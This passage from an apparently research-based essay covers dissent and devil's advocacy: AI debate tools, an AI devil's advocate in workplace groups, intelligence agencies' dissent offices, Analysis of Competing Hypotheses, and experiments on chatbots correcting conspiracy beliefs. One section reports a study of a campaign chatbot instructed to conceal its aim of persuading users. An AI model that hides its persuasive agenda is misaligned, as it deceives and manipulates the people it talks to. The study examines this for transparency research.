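With the debating characters, people looked about 16% longer at material that disagreed with them than at material that agreed, after adjusting for length, and this difference was statistically significant. With the search engine, they looked about 10% longer at opposing material, but that difference was not significant. Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the debates reduced confirmation bias more effectively. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two conditions differ, and the percentages are not far apart.

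Eye tracking also can't show why someone looks longer at an opposing argument. Given Edwards and Smith's findings, they could as easily be searching for flaws as considering it with an open mind.

Beliefs changed at about the same rate in both conditions. People kept the same position in 62.5% of cases after a debate and 68.2% after using the search engine, a difference that could well be due to chance. They became less supportive of the proposal under discussion more often after a debate (24.4% of cases) than after using the search engine (11.8%). But this doesn't mean they became less supportive of their own view, since someone who began by opposing space colonization and ended up opposing it more strongly counts as "less supportive". Part of the shift may come from what people read, since they selected slightly more characters who opposed the proposals (an average of 1.97 per round) than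 characters who supported them (1.73).

We cannot tell whether these users became more accurate, because the questions had no agreed answer. The interviews are more encouraging about resistance. Nobody complained of hearing opposing views, and some people sought them out. One participant kept generating characters until one disagreed with the opinion they had been hearing most. Another changed their mind about animal testing after reading that alternative technologies could produce comparable data. The same participant was unmoved on corporate tax because the characters relied on an argument the participant had already rejected. These users cared whether an argument told them something new. Several also complained that the debate never reached a solution.

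### An AI that takes the junior's side

People with the least power find it hardest to disagree, and an assigned critic could help them by disagreeing first. Nemeth points out that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to speak, because a majority's power comes from being unanimous.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 48 people in South Korea, in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups decided which employee to promote and which company to sign a contract with. The briefings steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards ambitious ones. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a 5,000-won bonus, so the junior had a reason to keep quiet.

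Each group did one task on its own and one with an AI devil's advocate built on GPT-4o, which posted an argument against the emerging consensus about every eight messages. Members then rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
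| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly, for seniors as well as juniors. The changes in safety and workload were small enough to be chance, though with only 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in how safe they felt. The evidence that juniors felt less isolated comes from interviews, in which one said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Neither task had a correct choice, so the experiment can't show whether the groups made better decisions.

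The rise in satisfaction is surprising, since Schweiger's devil's advocacy groups and Chiang and colleagues' teams were unhappy. One difference is that the AI here took the side of someone in the group. Another is that it seems to have worked less by persuading people than by making disagreement normal, and people can enjoy a more open discussion without changing their minds.

Even so, the effect seemed to wear off within a 20-minute task. One senior found the AI a useful trigger at first but later "kind of tended to ignore it". A junior thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it would be better to save the energy and decide without the AI.

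### When a known role helps

There is little evidence for a common defence of devil's advocacy, that people don't take offence at a critic who is only doing a job. In Jamieson's research, people criticized by assigned advocates felt bullied, even though the advocates kept apologizing. Varol (2018), summarizing the research on sincere dissent for general readers, reports that people liked devil's advocates and sincere dissenters about equally. If that is right, a critic assigned the role is somewhat less influential than a sincere dissenter and no better liked.

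A devil's advocate whose role is known seems to cause the least trouble when it objects to something other than the user's own opinion. Chiang and colleagues' advocate improved accuracy when it criticized another AI's prediction. Lee and colleagues' advocate gave the junior member an ally, and Shi and colleagues' characters attacked one another. In each case, users could take up an objection without admitting that they had been wrong. The experiments were very different and none measured reactance directly, so this is only a reasonable guess. An assistant could apply it by criticizing a document, a plan or its own earlier answer instead of the person.

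When people know a devil's advocate was assigned, they ignore it most easily if they can predict its objections. Participants tuned out advocates that repeated themselves or spoke up on schedule. A contrarian assistant is predictable by design, and its users will talk to it for months rather than 20 minutes. Skilful delivery may make them slower to tune it out. MacBride (2015) describes work by Lindred Greer at Stanford on teams with one careful contrarian, who points out weaknesses so tactfully that the others don't experience it as conflict. But tact doesn't give people a reason to think a particular objection matters.

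One way to supply a reason is to have people argue against their own view. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist about an investment firm whose staff, once they have decided to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She calls this a kind of clone of authentic dissent. The exercise resembles "consider the opposite" but takes much more effort. An assistant could supply the questions, but few people would do this for an everyday decision.

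Alternatively, the assistant could object only when it has grounds to, and tell users that it does so. Its objections should then carry information that automatic ones lack, but whether people would respond to them as they do to a sincere human dissenter is an open question. Nemeth's design would be well suited to testing this. Two groups would read identical objections from the same AI, one believing that the AI had been instructed to disagree and the other that it had weighed the evidence and reached a different conclusion. If the second group thought more widely while the first only defended its existing views, the case for a candid assistant over a contrarian one would be much stronger.

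## How intelligence agencies organize dissent, and what the record shows

Intelligence agencies have employed official dissenters for about fifty years, often on questions where a wrong answer leaves a country unprepared for war. Their experience can show how a critic's influence changes over years in the job, which a 20-minute experiment can't. But most of what outsiders know comes from inquiries into disasters, leaks, and people defending their reputations, so the evidence is a set of case reports.

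### Israel creates an office to disagree

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973, although Israeli spies had obtained Egypt's war plan months earlier. Senior officers in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, believed that Egypt would not attack until it could overcome the Israeli air force, so they took the build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise.

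Some of their colleagues disagreed. *Between Two Failures* (Bar-Joseph, 2025), a Hebrew article comparing 1973 with 2023, describes several branch heads who thought the evidence pointed to war. Albert Sudai, who ran the political section of the Egyptian branch, was sure for a week that war was coming and said so in every forum he could, while his superior thought Egypt was deterred. But when Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, briefed the cabinet, he said flatly that war was not on the agenda and did not mention the disagreement, so the ministers never heard the dissenting view.

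After the war, the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. The commission wanted other bodies, including the Mossad and the foreign ministry, to produce their own assessments so that ministers would not depend on Aman alone. Aman also set up a devil's advocate office, often called *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

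*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) explains how the office was meant to work. Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers arguing against the assessments of Aman's departments, and others about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else considered likely. The papers went straight to the head of Aman and all the major decision makers, so analysts could not block criticism of their work.

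Ordinary analysts also had the right to write a "different opinion" memo criticizing their department's conclusions, and Kuperwasser wrote that senior officers did not criticize those who did. He acknowledged that analysts seldom used the memos, perhaps because the official assessment already reflected their views. Kuperwasser had run Aman's research division until the year before, so he was describing a system he had helped to manage.

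### What the office warned of before 7 October 2023

The head of the office warned four times in one week that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which recounts a report by Israel's Channel 12. He sent notes to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, and repeated the warning in a speech on the 26th and at a meeting before the head of Aman the next day. He argued that Hamas had new reasons to act, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

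This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had an obvious interest in having been right. But he named dates and said the notes had gone to many people, which would make a false claim easy to expose. His warning also seems to have fallen well short of what happened. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a Channel 12 story whose headline, in translation, quotes him as imagining "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". On 7 October thousands of Hamas fighters and others crossed the border and killed about 1,200 people.

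Hanauer and Connell, who studied the failure for a US defence research institute, conclude that nobody appeared to act on the warnings. Other agencies shared the prevailing view that Israel had deterred Hamas. According to Israel National News, Mossad judged in a paper about two weeks before the attack that Hamas's leaders in Gaza were not seeking a military confrontation.

Two weeks before the attack, the head of Israel's Southern Command asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas, according to Kuperwasser's 2025 Hebrew article *The "Perfect Storm"*. The job went to the officer in charge of Palestinian affairs in the research division, not to the devil's advocate office. That officer concluded that the assessment should stand.

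According to the same article, it is not known whether the office had a different view of Gaza, but if it did, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph writes that nobody of middle or senior rank is known to have challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. Both statements conflict with Channel 12's January 2024 report. Either the two specialists doubted the officer's letter, or the office had made so little impression that neither knew about the letter.

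### Why the office lost its influence

In a 2025 article, Kuperwasser described the office very differently than he had 18 years earlier. He wrote that people had paid less attention to it over the years, mainly because they knew that the opposing view it presented was not necessarily its own. This is close to what Bayes' rule predicts for an adviser whose job is to object, and to what experiments on assigned and sincere dissent found.

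The office had also shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell think that working apart from the other analysts protected it from groupthink and improved its analysis, but made it easier to ignore. They doubt that more staff would have changed the outcome, because the leaders who received its warnings were unwilling to be persuaded.

People whose objections were plainly sincere were also dismissed. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, told her superiors that Hamas was training for an invasion plan Israel had already obtained. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers watching the border reported people with maps examining the fence almost constantly, and a commander threatened one of them with a court martial for talking "nonsense". So the artificial role can't fully explain the office's failure. Rank mattered, and Hanauer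 and Connell suspect that sex did too, since most of these soldiers were women.

The "different opinion" memo was meant for people like the sergeant, but Kuperwasser reports that nobody published one before the attack. Her warnings reached only a few people, whereas a formal memo would have gone to senior officers and required a response. He also writes that the organization firmly suppressed people who voiced other views, so those who disagreed may have thought it risky to write a memo.

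The commission's idea of several independent assessments also worked poorly. By 2023, at least five bodies had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but they used similar information and methods. If five bodies each have a 30% chance of spotting an attack and work independently, the chance that at least one will spot it is 83%. If they all reason alike from the same reports, that chance stays close to 30%. Several AI assistants built on the same language model could have the same weakness.

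Kuperwasser says that Aman and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, have begun to strengthen their internal review since the attack. He also wants analysts to write their own doubts into every assessment. In his example, analysts on the night before the attack might have given a 30% chance that Hamas was preparing a limited ground raid, and a 30% chance that such a raid would come immediately. The combined 9% chance would have justified waking the troops. He also suggests using AI to find contradictions between incoming reports and the prevailing view, and to raise possibilities that analysts have dismissed. Under both proposals, doubt would be tied to particular evidence rather than raised automatically.

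### Team B: outsiders with a view of their own

American agencies drew lessons from the 1973 war too. *Analytical Tradecraft* (Marchio, 2023), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a largely forgotten attempt to bring devil's advocacy into US intelligence in the mid-1970s. A much better-known experiment followed in 1976, when CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts compete with the government's analysts in assessing the Soviet Union's nuclear forces.

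The president's board of outside intelligence advisers had pressed for the exercise because its members thought the official estimates were too relaxed. The government's analysts were Team A. Three outside teams, together called Team B, saw the same secret material and covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The team on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became the best known. It told Bush and the advisory board that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Its conclusions soon leaked to the press.

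The critics on Pipes's team believed what they wrote, but the organizers had chosen them partly for those beliefs. A Senate intelligence subcommittee concluded in 1978 that the team represented only one part of the range of expert opinion.

Many of the team's predictions were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the episode in the 1990s, put the actual number at 235. When the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former US intelligence analyst and diplomat, later judged that virtually all the team's criticisms of the official estimates had been wrong.

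Pipes continued to defend the team, arguing that its main job had been to correct the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. That habit is fair to criticize in any analyst. But a 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. Team B had pushed to raise estimates that were already too high.

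Dissent can do more harm when it persuades people than when everyone ignores it. Team B, for example, attracted wide attention and helped critics of détente argue for more military spending.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

US intelligence agencies are allowed to record their disagreement in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment that goes to the president, senior officials and Congress. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) did so in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

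Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. INR disagreed, saying the evidence did not make a compelling case. It thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. The Department of Energy's experts agreed about the tubes but still thought the program had restarted.

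After the invasion, US inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to revive it. INR was right on this point, but it had not dissented from the estimate's claims about chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong.

The dissent had little visible effect on policy. It appeared in the opening summary of the secret estimate and in more detail later, so readers had a chance to see it. The public version, released the same month, mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but it didn't name them and left out INR's broader objection. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the full estimate.

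Even so, the record helped investigators afterwards by showing who had objected, to what and why. In 1973, by contrast, the Israeli cabinet heard only one view, and the others came to light only through an inquiry.

### From the Red Cell to a rule for every analyst

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a small group of analysts whose job was to write papers that would make senior officials uncomfortable. Two of its papers leaked in 2010. One was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. According to a notice on the papers, the group's task was to provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint.

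The label keeps readers from mistaking the paper for the CIA's considered judgment, a kind of confusion that a contrarian assistant can cause. But it also gives them an easy reason to ignore the paper. Officials have praised the papers, but there is no public count of how often they changed a decision or turned out to be right.

Experts can also doubt a conclusion that turns out to be correct. In 2011, officials brought in a separate red team to question the CIA's case that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. According to Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, with the red team at the low end. Bin Laden was there, and President Obama ordered the raid despite the doubt, so the doubt did no harm. It would have been valuable if the CIA had been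 wrong.

After the intelligence failures over 11 September and Iraq, Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "red-team analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". That wording gives the director much discretion, and the law doesn't require anyone to read the analysis.

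The more demanding rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts across the agencies. Hanauer and Connell cite the version last amended in December 2022. The directive requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives to their main explanation, especially when they are very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. It also standardizes words for probability, so "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%.

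This approach makes analysts, rather than a special office, responsible for questioning their judgments. They must say what else could explain the evidence, but they don't have to oppose their own conclusions. This is closer to what a candid assistant would do than a contrarian one. The drawback is that analysts who are attached to an explanation also decide which alternatives are plausible.

Rules like these depend on leaders who tolerate unwelcome answers. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. A council memo released little more than a week earlier had contradicted the Trump administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization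 of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for inconvenient analysis. Whichever is true, analysts who see their superiors dismissed after an unwelcome assessment may hesitate to write another.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

The best-known method for getting analysts to take alternatives seriously is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He worried that analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence fits, as Wason's students did with their number rules. Because the same evidence often fits several explanations, this can make a wrong one look well supported. ACH has eight steps:

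1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between them.
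5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them, favouring the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few crucial items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Say what future events would show that the conclusion is wrong.

Egypt's build-up in October 1973 is a good example. Aman first explained it as an exercise and then, a day before the war, as fear of an Israeli attack. The evidence in this table comes from Bar-Joseph's account, but the marks (C for consistent, I for inconsistent) are only illustrative.

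| Evidence | Exercise | Fear of Israeli attack | Planned Egyptian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt has begun a large exercise | C | C | C |
| Reinforcements and ammunition convoys are unusually large | I | C | C |
| Egyptian troops are clearing minefields and preparing crossing points | C | I | C |
| Soviet advisers and their families are leaving in a hurry | I | C | C |
| Egypt lacks the aircraft to strike Israeli air bases | C | C | I |
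| **Inconsistent items** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The first row can be removed because its evidence fits every explanation. The exercise then looks like the weakest explanation, and the other two are tied. Step 6 breaks the tie. The only mark against a planned attack depends on the assumption that Egypt would not fight without those aircraft, but Israel had a report from a well-placed source that President Sadat had decided in October 1972 to go to war without waiting for more weapons. Without that mark, nothing in the table counts against an attack.

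The example also shows how bias can persist when analysts use the method. An analyst who was sure that Egypt was deterred would keep the last mark and might decide that clearing minefields was part of a drill. ACH lets colleagues see these choices but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

Counting marks also departs from Bayes' rule by giving each piece of evidence the same weight. In the table, the Soviet departure and the convoys each count as one mark. Suppose, though, that the departure was ten times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and the convoys twice as likely. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack against an exercise by 20, enough to raise a 5% chance to about 50%.

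ACH also can't help if analysts have already ruled out the correct hypothesis. Kuperwasser reports that Aman used the method occasionally before 2023, but that its analysts had dismissed the possibility of a broad ground attack from Gaza despite extensive information that Hamas was training for one.

### Does the method work?

Paul Lehner and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in 2008 with 24 people, some of whom had experience as intelligence analysts. Participants received evidence in stages about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* and judged what had caused it. They tended to give more weight to evidence that supported the explanation they already favoured. ACH reduced this bias, but only among people without professional experience in analysis. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit for the professionals and could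 also have exaggerated the benefit for the others.

In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a larger test that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts used statistics about several fictional tribes to judge which one a person belonged to, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made the analysts' judgments less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps, which may explain part of the problem but also makes ACH unlikely to help much in a busy office.

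In a related paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy, while ACH did not. Martha Whitesmith of King's College London tested a version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff and found no sign that it reduced confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.

These experiments used artificial problems, short training and people working alone, whereas Heuer wanted colleagues with different views to draw up the hypotheses together. ACH may still help a team find its disagreements or explain its reasoning to others. But there is little evidence that it makes individual analysts less biased or more accurate, even though it has been a standard part of their training for years.

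The main evidence for structured techniques comes from a RAND Corporation review of a sample of US intelligence reports by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce. It found that reports using the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. Hanauer and Connell cite this finding when they argue that the techniques could have helped Israel. But the review did not show that these reports were more accurate, and the most careful authors may have been more likely to use the techniques. It also found that US agencies had not systematically evaluated whether the techniques worked.

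The National Interest's *What Israel Can Learn from U.S. Intelligence Failures* recommends that Israel look to the reforms that followed American failures in the early 2000s. Those reforms are sensible responses to known mistakes, but nobody has shown how many new mistakes they prevented, which weakens the case for copying them.

### Has official dissent become a ritual?

Critics of permanent devil's advocates say that organizations get used to them, so people expect the objection, hear it politely and carry on. Bar-Joseph makes a broader version of this complaint, calling the legacy of the 1973 war mostly ceremonial. Every anniversary brought a promise that Israel had learned its lesson.

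Routine opposition can also make the critic unwelcome. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review from Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies, summarizes a history of the Israeli office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza. In their account, the office was meant to unsettle people, but its methods strained its relations with analysts and could exclude it from the discussions where it needed to be heard. Its effectiveness depended heavily on how much the head of Aman trusted the person running it. They would prefer the office to combine confrontation with conversation, so that analysts would feel it was there to help them.

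The office's defenders say its purpose is to create competition between interpretations, which makes the main analysts explain their assumptions and do better work, so it should not be judged by whether its own assessments prove right. They also argue that "without an institution of supervision, there is no culture of supervision". They have a point, since junior people rarely volunteer to contradict a general. But if the office doesn't have to be right, its defenders need other evidence that it improves the work, such as assessments that analysts revised after reading its papers, and the events of September 2023 provide none.

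A better reply to the critics is that formal dissent preserves minority views. The best example is the Iraq estimate, in which INR voluntarily objected to particular claims and gave its reasons under its own name. The "different opinion" memo could have done the same in Israel. This defence supports a right to disagree but not a duty to disagree with everything, because an office that objects to every assessment can make a sincere objection easy to miss.

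### Why famous failures are misleading

Inquiries after a disaster examine only cases where the majority was wrong, so the ignored warnings they nearly always find don't show that leaders should listen to dissenters more often. Suppose an agency makes 200 assessments and 10 prove badly mistaken. One devil's advocate objects to all 200, and another objects to only 20, including 6 of the mistaken ones. Inquiries into the 10 mistakes would find that the first advocate warned about all of them and the second about only 6, even though the second's objections were right 30% of the time and the first's only 5%.

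| | Objects to everything | Objects selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a warning on file | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Objections that were right | 10 of 200 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Investigators who examined only the 10 failures would prefer the first advocate, who had warned of every one. But leaders would have learned nothing from those warnings at the time, because the first advocate always objected. The second advocate missed four failures but gave leaders a reason to look harder at 20 particular assessments.

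The same problem affects the evidence from Israel. The head of the office gave specific reasons for his warnings in September 2023 and repeated them within days, which suggests they were more than routine. But nobody outside the system knows how many warnings the office had issued in previous years, or how many came true. Part of its job was to describe disasters that others thought unlikely, so it was bound to be right sometimes.

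The events of spring 1973 show how much an inquiry's conclusions can depend on when it is held. Excellent sources told Israel that Egypt and Syria would attack in mid-May. Syria then asked for a delay, and no attack came. Analysts who had dismissed the warning seemed to have been right, and Bar-Joseph writes that this strengthened their belief that Egypt would not fight. An inquiry held that June might have praised them for resisting a false alarm.

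Successes are even harder to see. If an objection leads an analyst to correct a draft, or a government to reinforce a border that an enemy then leaves alone, there is no disaster to investigate. The public record may therefore understate both how often dissent helps and how often it wastes time or misleads. To measure this, an agency would have to log every objection at the time, with a probability and a deadline, and later record what happened and whether the objection changed a decision. Makers of an AI assistant could collect much of this information automatically by storing each objection with the user's answers before and after it.

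## Experiments on how an AI should present counterevidence

Even when an assistant has good grounds to object, its makers must choose whether it debates users or just informs them, how much it writes, and whether it discloses that it is meant to change their minds. In experiments with AI chatbots, these choices have mostly had less effect on beliefs than whether the chatbot gave relevant evidence. In studies of human conversations, manner has mattered more, especially for whether people want to talk to each other again.

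### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with the language model GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it. The model condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which tried to persuade them that the theory was false by answering the reasons they had given. A control group talked with it about an unrelated topic. Both groups then rated the statement again.

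Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science* later flagged the paper because of problems with the public dataset and inconsistent screening of participants. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The 20% drop and the two-month effect remained. Brendan Nyhan, who helped make the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

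The method may also work on new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that conversations with a chatbot can reduce belief in theories that are still emerging.

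However, correcting one belief doesn't remove the bias behind it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that discussing misinformation with an AI did not lastingly improve people's ability to recognize it on their own.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The model in the 2024 experiments gave evidence, but it was also polite, wordy and apparently neutral, and it answered people's replies. Any of these features could explain why it worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to find out which mattered. Their first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, who began about 82% confident in their theory on average.

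| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform, not persuade | The model's goal was to give accurate information about the evidence | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model kept its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants read that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
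| Disclosed aim | Participants read that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| General statement | The statement that participants rated left out the evidence they had cited | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. It still said the theory was false, but relied on stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It was as friendly as the standard chatbot, so friendliness did not make up for the missing evidence.

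The name "no facts" is slightly misleading, because the model's instructions also ruled out counterarguments, critical thinking and alternative explanations. So the experiment shows that people needed reasons of some kind, but it doesn't show whether the facts mattered more than the reasoning.

The standard chatbot was told to talk people out of the theory. Another version, the closest to a candid assistant, was told to describe the main evidence and explain which claims were true or false. It did much less to build rapport but gave about as much evidence, and belief in the theory fell just as far. An assistant may therefore be able to change people's minds without setting out to.

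Short replies worked at least as well as long ones, even though the model wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than giving a lot of it.

The debate and disclosed-aim versions were limited tests because the researchers added only a sentence or two to what participants read beforehand. They left the model's instructions unchanged, so the chatbot was no more combative than usual. Participants in both groups also read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have weakened the effect of the added wording. These results suggest that calling a conversation a debate doesn't make good evidence less persuasive. They don't show that an aggressive chatbot would do as well, which is doubtful because Velez and Liu found that vitriolic arguments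 made people's positions more extreme.

The other two versions tested whether the original result came from how the researchers measured belief. Participants might have conceded only that the evidence they cited was wrong, while still believing the theory. Explaining their evidence might also have changed their confidence before the conversation began. Changing the statement or the order of the questions made no clear difference, so neither explanation seems likely.

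A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether people needed a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Only 0.8% of people dropped out after starting the single-message version, compared with 5.1% for the full conversation, and technical failures explained only part of the gap.

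### How far these results go

The first experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the standard effect, so a change in manner that made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive could easily have gone unnoticed. The safest conclusion is that removing evidence and reasoning reduces persuasiveness much more than any other change the researchers tried.

Most people also kept their belief, though with less confidence. After the standard conversation, average confidence was still 70 out of 100 in the first experiment and 66 in the second. Of those who had started above the midpoint in the second experiment, 23% ended below it.

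Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with the two from 2024 and found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points relative to the control groups. The source seems to matter less than one might expect. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

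When the researchers asked people why they had changed their minds, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Those who weren't persuaded often complained that the AI was biased or that its answers lacked depth or evidence. People don't always know what persuaded them, but these explanations fit the experimental results.

The results are good evidence that counterevidence can change beliefs. The biggest gap is whether people outside an experiment would go back to an assistant that supplied it. The researchers recruited participants through an online survey platform and paid them. Participants didn't know in advance that the study was about conspiracy theories, and they couldn't pick a different chatbot if they disliked the one they got.

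### Telling people that the AI wants to persuade them

Telling people more about a chatbot's purpose can make it much less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. They all used the same chatbot, but some saw more information about it first.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
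|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide its aim of persuading them, halved the effect. People who saw the instructions rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative and argued back more in their heads. But they were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. This looks more like sensible caution about a source with an agenda than the angry reaction that reactance theory describes.

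In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, disclosing the aim had no clear effect. One possible reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed something worse: a campaign was behind the chatbot, and it had orders to conceal its purpose. Another is that people may rely more on the speaker's motives when judging a policy than when judging whether a specific claim is true. The two results are also closer than they seem. In *Just the Facts*, the disclosed-aim version reduced belief by an estimated 1.8 points less than the standard one, but the interval ran from 6.1 points less to 2.5 more. Disclosure could therefore have reduced the effect by a third without the researchers detecting it.

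An honest assistant therefore probably loses some, but not all, of its persuasiveness by stating its aim. Neither experiment tested the disclosure a contrarian assistant would have to make, which is that it would have objected whatever the user believed.

### How much information to give

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, also suggests that facts and evidence persuade people. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points, while those that concentrated on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Strategies based on the user's moral values or on deep canvassing, a style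 of sympathetic conversation, were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to what the researchers knew about a person added less than one point. Costello and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Just the Facts*. In experiments during elections in Canada and Poland, AI canvassers became far less persuasive when researchers removed their factual claims.

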